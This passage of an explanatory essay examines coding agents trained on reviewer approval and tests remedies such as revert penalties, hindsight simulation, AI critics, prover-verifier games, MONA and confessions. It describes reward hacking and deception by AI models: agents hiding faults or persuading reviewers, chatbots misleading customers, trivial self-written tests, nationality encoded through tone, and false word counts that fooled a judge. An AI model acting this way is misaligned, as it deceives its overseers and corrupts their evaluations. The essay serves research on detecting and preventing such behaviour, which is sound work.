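*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests.

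| Measure | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so engineers don't appear to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out quality costs. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

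A flat revert rate does make some problems unlikely. If the agents had often broken the product in obvious ways, developers would probably have undone many more changes. But reverts depend on people noticing faults and choosing to undo the change. Let *w* be the share of merged changes that are wrong, *d* the share of those that somebody notices, and *v* the share of noticed faults that people fix by reverting. The revert rate is then roughly

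r = w · d · v.

If 10% of changes are wrong, people notice half of those, and they revert 40% of what they notice, the revert rate is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 2%. If 20% are wrong but people notice only a quarter of those, the rate is still 2%. An agent that learned to hide its faults would raise the share of changes that are wrong and lower the share of those that people notice.

The company's developers had less attention for each pull request, since the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly found that human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI and non-AI pull requests. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments on average than people's, and He and colleagues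 found about 9% more human comments on AI-written pull requests than on comparable ones. Reviewers may therefore read AI code more closely even while they have less time overall.

Growth in the number of pull requests also lowers the revert rate. Reverts come some time after the merge, so the rate divides reverts of pull requests from an earlier period, when there were fewer, by the larger current total. If reverts took two months and the number of pull requests grew 10% a month, the rate would be about 17% lower than with no growth. Reverts per developer at the company rose 1.4-fold, while pull requests rose an estimated 1.8-fold in the same model.

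AI-written pull requests were also less likely to be reverts of earlier changes. This figure reflects which tool people use to undo changes and doesn't show whether AI or people wrote the changes being undone.

Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues can't tell whether these requests fixed old faults or new ones introduced by AI. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, but this finding covers only fixes by the same person in the same repository.

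The change to the hotel's date function would probably never count toward the revert rate. A developer who traced the misplaced guest to it would be unlikely to revert it, because that would bring back the error on 25 December. The developer would write a new fix instead, and the company would count two merged pull requests.

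## Training and review designs tested as remedies

The agent lost no reward for misreading the dates, because it was rewarded when the reviewer approved the fix, weeks before a guest arrived on the wrong day. A developer could take the reward back when a merged change turns out to be wrong, help reviewers find faults before they approve, or reward the agent for something other than approval. Researchers have tested versions of these remedies, mostly on tasks much simpler than a pull request. Nobody appears to have tested one on an agent trained on real code reviews.

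### Penalties for changes that people revert

In the invented example, reviewers approve 78.75% of the persuasive agent's pull requests and 69.25% of the better coder's. Suppose that an approval earns 1, and that the developer subtracts a penalty *P* whenever somebody reverts a wrong change. Let ρ be the share of wrong, approved changes that people revert. An agent's average reward per pull request is then

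A − ρ · P · W,

where *A* is its approval rate and *W* is the share of its pull requests that are both wrong and approved. *W* is 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14 for the better coder and 0.45 × 0.65 ≈ 0.29 for the persuasive agent. The better coder earns more only if

ρ · P > (0.7875 − 0.6925) / (0.2925 − 0.14) ≈ 0.62.

The penalty has to be about 2.1 times the reward for an approval if people revert 30% of the wrong changes, and about 6.2 times if they revert only 10%.

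This assumes that people revert both agents' wrong changes equally often. But an agent that learned to get faults past reviewers may also have learned to make them harder to notice later. In the table, the share of wrong changes that people revert stays at 30% for the better coder and falls for the persuasive agent.

| Better coder's wrong changes that people revert | Persuasive agent's wrong changes that people revert | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the reward for an approval |
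|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 2.1 |
| 30% | 20% | 5.8 |
| 30% | 15% | 51 |
| 30% | 14% | No penalty is large enough |

In the last row, the better coder loses more to the penalty than the persuasive agent does, so raising it puts the better coder at a greater disadvantage. Counting later repairs as well as reverts would catch faults like the one in the date fix, but someone would have to trace each repair to the change that caused the problem.

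Large penalties can also lead an agent to decline tasks it usually gets wrong. A wrong change that reviewers approve still earns a positive reward on average unless the revert rate times the penalty (ρ · P) is more than 1, so a 30% revert rate requires a penalty above 3.3. With ρ · P at 2, an agent that gets 20% of some kind of task right would lose about 0.15 per attempt at the better coder's approval rates. It would do better to decline such tasks, much as Composer avoided bad verdicts until Cursor changed its reward. The penalty also can't be applied until the change is reverted.

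### Showing evaluators the consequences first

Simulating the consequences removes the wait. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots that advise customers, and showed the evaluator a simulated outcome of the advice before asking for a rating. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

immediate rating = Σ b(s) · U(s) and hindsight rating = Σ P(s) · U(s).

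Here *s* is a possible state of the world, such as a television having the resolution the customer needs, and U(s) is what the purchase is worth to the customer in that state. The customer's belief *b* comes from the conversation, so the chatbot can raise the immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic. The probabilities *P* come from a world model that doesn't use the conversation. That model may be wrong, but the chatbot can't gain by influencing it.

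In the main experiment, a customer chose among three products. The chatbot had a table of their prices and features, which the customer couldn't see. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close it was to the cheapest suitable price. A larger language model played the customers, predicted the outcomes and supplied the ratings. When Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the purchase score fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did.

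Two hundred people then used the trained chatbots and gave one rating right after the conversation and another after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
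| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Approval rates for coding agents could be just as uninformative.

The outcomes in this experiment depended on a few facts in a table, and the participants tried only ten scenarios. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with several stages would need more elaborate simulations. Code has the advantage that a developer can run it instead of imagining what it would do. The booking site could run old spreadsheets through the new date function and show the reviewer the resulting calendar beside the guests' actual arrival dates. The reviewer would then notice the misplaced guests, provided the spreadsheets included ambiguous dates from French hotels.

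### AI critics that look for bugs

Reviewers also need help with faults that a simulation misses. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of code. They needed bugs in known locations, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings and used its scores to train CriticGPT.

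Contractors preferred a critic model's critique to a human's in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors. The critic models also caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. But the models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Contractors who worked with a critic model wrote more thorough critiques than contractors alone and made fewer false claims than the model alone.

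McAleese and colleagues assumed that better ratings would lead to a better model, because testing this was too expensive. They note that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own, which a model trained on the ratings might exploit. The code in their study was also short, with no repository to explore.

Later critics can work with whole projects. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, which can read the entire repository and run code. They chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. A comment is worth making only if

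p · S − V − (1 − p) · F > 0,

where *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. If a correct comment saves an hour, checking takes ten minutes and a false alarm costs twenty, the reviewer should comment only when *p* exceeds 37.5%. Less certain doubts, perhaps including one about 03/04/2026, would never reach the developer.

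OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues regard these two rates as similar and conclude that Codex hasn't learned to evade its own reviewer, though they acknowledge that the measure is indirect. Comments on agents' code might lead to fewer changes because they are less accurate or because developers care less about fixing it. Neither rate covers faults that the reviewer missed.

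Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured missed faults directly. They gave three Claude models 90 agent-written patches for Django, the Python web framework. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but Shen and colleagues classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using a stricter set of tests called SWE-ABS and a further check of each label. The reviewers could run code but couldn't use the internet or see the agents' descriptions. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

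| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all settings, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong patches and rejected about 9% of the correct ones. Reviews cost an average of about 9 cents with Opus and half a cent with Haiku. The patches were unusually hard to judge because all of them had already passed a set of tests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not have required what the stricter test checked, and without those patches the evidence that effort helps disappears. Shen and Zhang work for a company that makes a tool with a built-in AI reviewer, though the results are not favorable to such reviewers.

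In the invented example, a critic can change which agent training favours, just as a penalty can. A critic that never stopped a correct change would have to stop 62% of the wrong changes that reviewers would otherwise approve before the better coder earned more reward. Opus at high effort stopped 55% of the wrong Django patches and also rejected some correct ones. This comparison assumes that the persuasive agent doesn't learn to write faults the critic misses.

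Developers can improve critics by combining several reviews of the same change. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment on 1,000 pull requests in which this raised F1 by up to 43.67%. F1 combines the share of faults a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are right. A critic can also learn from test results instead of human ratings. *ExecuCritic* (2026) describes a critic whose training reward depends on what happens when the code runs. The researchers saw no reward hacking, but the method needs runnable tests for every training task, and refactoring and documentation tasks often lack them.

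*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta of a tool that suggests fixes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took over 5% longer with the suggestions than without them.

### Work that a weaker checker can verify

Another approach is to train the model to produce work that is easier to check. OpenAI researchers Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. Rewarding correctness alone therefore doesn't guarantee work that people can review.

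Their alternative has two models that train in turn. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, and a larger prover writes solutions in one of two roles:

- As the *helpful* prover, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier.
- As the *sneaky* prover, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

In each round, the verifier trains on solutions from earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, and then the prover trains against the new verifier. The sneaky provers supply convincing mistakes, which teach the verifier not to accept solutions merely because they look right.

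By the end of training, the helpful prover was much more accurate than at the start, and contractors judged its solutions as reliably as those of the original model. The verifier also became harder to fool. In the experiment closest to training on approval, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers that earned reward only for convincing the verifier, whether or not their solutions were correct. Against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's training compute, such a prover could raise its score while its accuracy fell below 20%, until the last of the five rounds. Against a verifier ten times larger, it could do this only in the first round. Training against a skilled checker that has seen many convincing mistakes is therefore much safer, at least when the checker is a model.

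Training a model to produce checkable solutions made it less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report its accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They propose using two models: a solver trained only for correctness, and a translator that rewrites the solver's solutions so that a verifier can check them, without changing the answer. In their experiment, the solver scored 57.0%, the translator's versions 56.9%, and their version of the earlier method 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and the low score for the earlier method may partly reflect how they implemented it.

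In code review, one model would write the date fix and another would write its description or reorganise the diff. The reward would depend on whether a verifier can tell correct changes from wrong ones. But training with either method requires knowing which answers are right. An answer key provides this for school mathematics, but a pull request usually has only incomplete tests, which is why it needed human review.

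### Approving each step without rewarding its effects

An agent can also make its own evaluation easier, for example by writing weak tests and then code that passes them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces the earlier step of writing them. Google DeepMind researchers propose to cut that connection. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train the agent to choose each step by

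immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be,

without adding any reward from later steps. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent can still make long-term plans, but only through steps that the overseer considers sensible when the agent takes them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on short Python problems. The agent, based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote test cases, and another model scored whether each one was valid and correct, but not how much the tests covered. The agent then wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all expected the same output, and programs that did little more than pass them. It earned high reward but did badly on separate tests it had never seen. With MONA, the agent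 earned less reward and did better on the unseen tests, although both kinds of training used the same scores. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary agents.

For the date fix, MONA would remove the reward for writing two easy tests to get the guess approved later. But Farquhar and colleagues say the method can't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as sycophancy. An agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think a step is good, whether through a persuasive description or a wrong fix that looks right.

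Their results also complicate the case for hindsight. In another task, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more sceptically when the researchers changed the applicant from Welsh to English. MONA prevented this, but the problem returned when the approval of each rewritten application depended on how well a frozen copy of the model then decided the loan.

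Farquhar and colleagues therefore argue that approval should depend on whether a step seems good in advance, not on what happens afterwards. Liang and colleagues recommend the opposite, but the two groups address different problems. Judging in hindsight removes the reward for creating false expectations about results the agent can't influence. It becomes risky when the agent can influence how people measure the results, for example by writing the tests or hiding faults from whoever decides on reverts. Replaying spreadsheets the agent has never handled would avoid most of that risk.

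An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think the method is probably unnecessary for early 2025 systems and recommend closer monitoring instead.

### A separate reward for honest reporting

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the main task. After its main answer, the model is prompted for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

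The judge of the confession can make mistakes too, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty may still earn more reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, it earns more by cheating. If lying about it afterwards would also fool the judge half the time, an honest admission earns more as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. That should be easy if the model points to the exact place where it cheated.

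OpenAI tested confessions with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using a deliberately weak judge to reward both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put false word counts after them, which the judge believed. As training went on, the judge became less accurate about the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. Across OpenAI's tests of bad behaviour, the chance that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess averaged 4.4%. That figure appears to count all responses, so if the model misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour.

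Most of the missed confessions happened because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is a serious limit for wrong code that looks right, because an agent that believes its date function is correct won't confess to an error in it. The list of uncertainties could still help if the agent knew it had guessed. Barak and colleagues add that confessions may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. In their later tests, training improved most kinds of confession but seemed to worsen those about deliberate underperformance.

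Keeping the rewards separate also makes confessions awkward to use in code review. If a reviewer rejects a change after reading that the agent guessed at ambiguous dates, the agent loses approval because it confessed. Training on that verdict would push it towards hiding the guess. To keep the rewards apart, a developer could show the reviewer the confession only after recording the verdict, or train only on reviews by people who hadn't read the confession. Either way, the confession would help catch wrong changes but wouldn't make the agent less likely to write them. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

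*Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training could in theory make a model worse at its ordinary work, because it changes the same weights the model uses for that work. It proposes instead to train honest reporting into a small set of additional weights, which stay switched off while the model does its main task.

### Automatic checks and what they miss

Simpler checks can compare the description with the diff, as Gong and colleagues' score does. Making that score part of the reward would discourage claims about changes that don't exist. But an agent could also raise its score by naming the kinds of file it had changed and matching the length of the description to the diff, without making the description more accurate. A stronger check would compare each claim with the session log, since Yang and colleagues found that a model with access to the agents' working records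 could identify most unfaithful claims. Omissions would remain hard to catch. The log would confirm that both date tests passed, but the check could flag the absence of 03/04/2026 only if it could tell that the date mattered.

Held-out tests are never shown to the agent and play no part in its reward. They exposed the trivial tests in the MONA experiment, and they can reveal wrong code that fools reviewers. Shen and colleagues report that the stricter SWE-ABS tests reject 18.6% (2,682 of 14,446) of the agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's original tests.

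Stricter tests also impose more unstated requirements. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 patches, they changed 11 labels. Eight patches were correct even though the stricter tests had rejected them, seven for lacking a detail of the official fix, such as a particular function name or message, that the issue didn't mention. The other three had passed every test but were wrong on some input that no test tried. The official fix can be wrong too. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* notes that when researchers enlarged the tests for two older sets of programming problems, they found defects in the original reference solutions.

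Maintainers rejected patches that passed held-out tests, which shows that these tests can't measure maintainability. The tests also lose their value if a developer keeps adjusting the training until the results improve, because the training then optimises for those tests too.

### Auditing a model before and after training

None of these remedies removes the need to measure whether training on approval has made wrong changes easier to approve. A developer could do this by adapting Wen and colleagues' experiment to pull requests:

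1. Give the same tasks to the model from before the approval training and the model from after it. Each writes its own code and description.
2. Decide which changes are wrong without using the reviewers' verdicts. Held-out tests can do most of the work, but experts should check every label, including those of changes that passed, by rules written in advance. The experts shouldn't know which model wrote a change.
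3. Keep the tasks that both models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. Mix in about as many correct changes, or reviewers will learn to reject everything.
4. Ask people who know the project to review the changes as they normally would, including running the code if they wish. They shouldn't know which model wrote a change, and nobody should review the same task twice.
5. Compare the two models' false approval rates, and do the same for the approval of correct changes.

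If approval of wrong changes rises but approval of correct ones doesn't, wrong changes have become harder to tell from correct ones. If both rise by a similar amount, reviewers have become more lenient towards the model's work, probably because of how the model presents it. Giving half of the reviewers the diffs without descriptions would show how much of the rise comes from the descriptions. A third model, trained for as long on a reward for correctness, would serve as a control, as one did in Wen and colleagues' study.

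The number of wrong changes needed per model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the false approval rates before and after training. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 30% to 48%, about the size that Wen and colleagues found, the audit needs about 110 wrong changes per model. A rise from 30% to 38% would need about 550.

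These figures assume independent judgements. If each reviewer judged ten wrong changes from a model, and some reviewers were more lenient than others, the audit would need a larger sample. A correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgements would multiply the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 210 per model.

With 110 wrong changes and 110 correct ones from each of the two models, reviewers would make 440 judgements. At ten minutes each, that is about 73 hours of work, though real pull requests could take much longer. This would cost little compared with training a commercial coding agent. The main obstacle for outside researchers is that usually only the developer has both versions of the model, but they could run the same audit on an open model that they had trained on approvals themselves.
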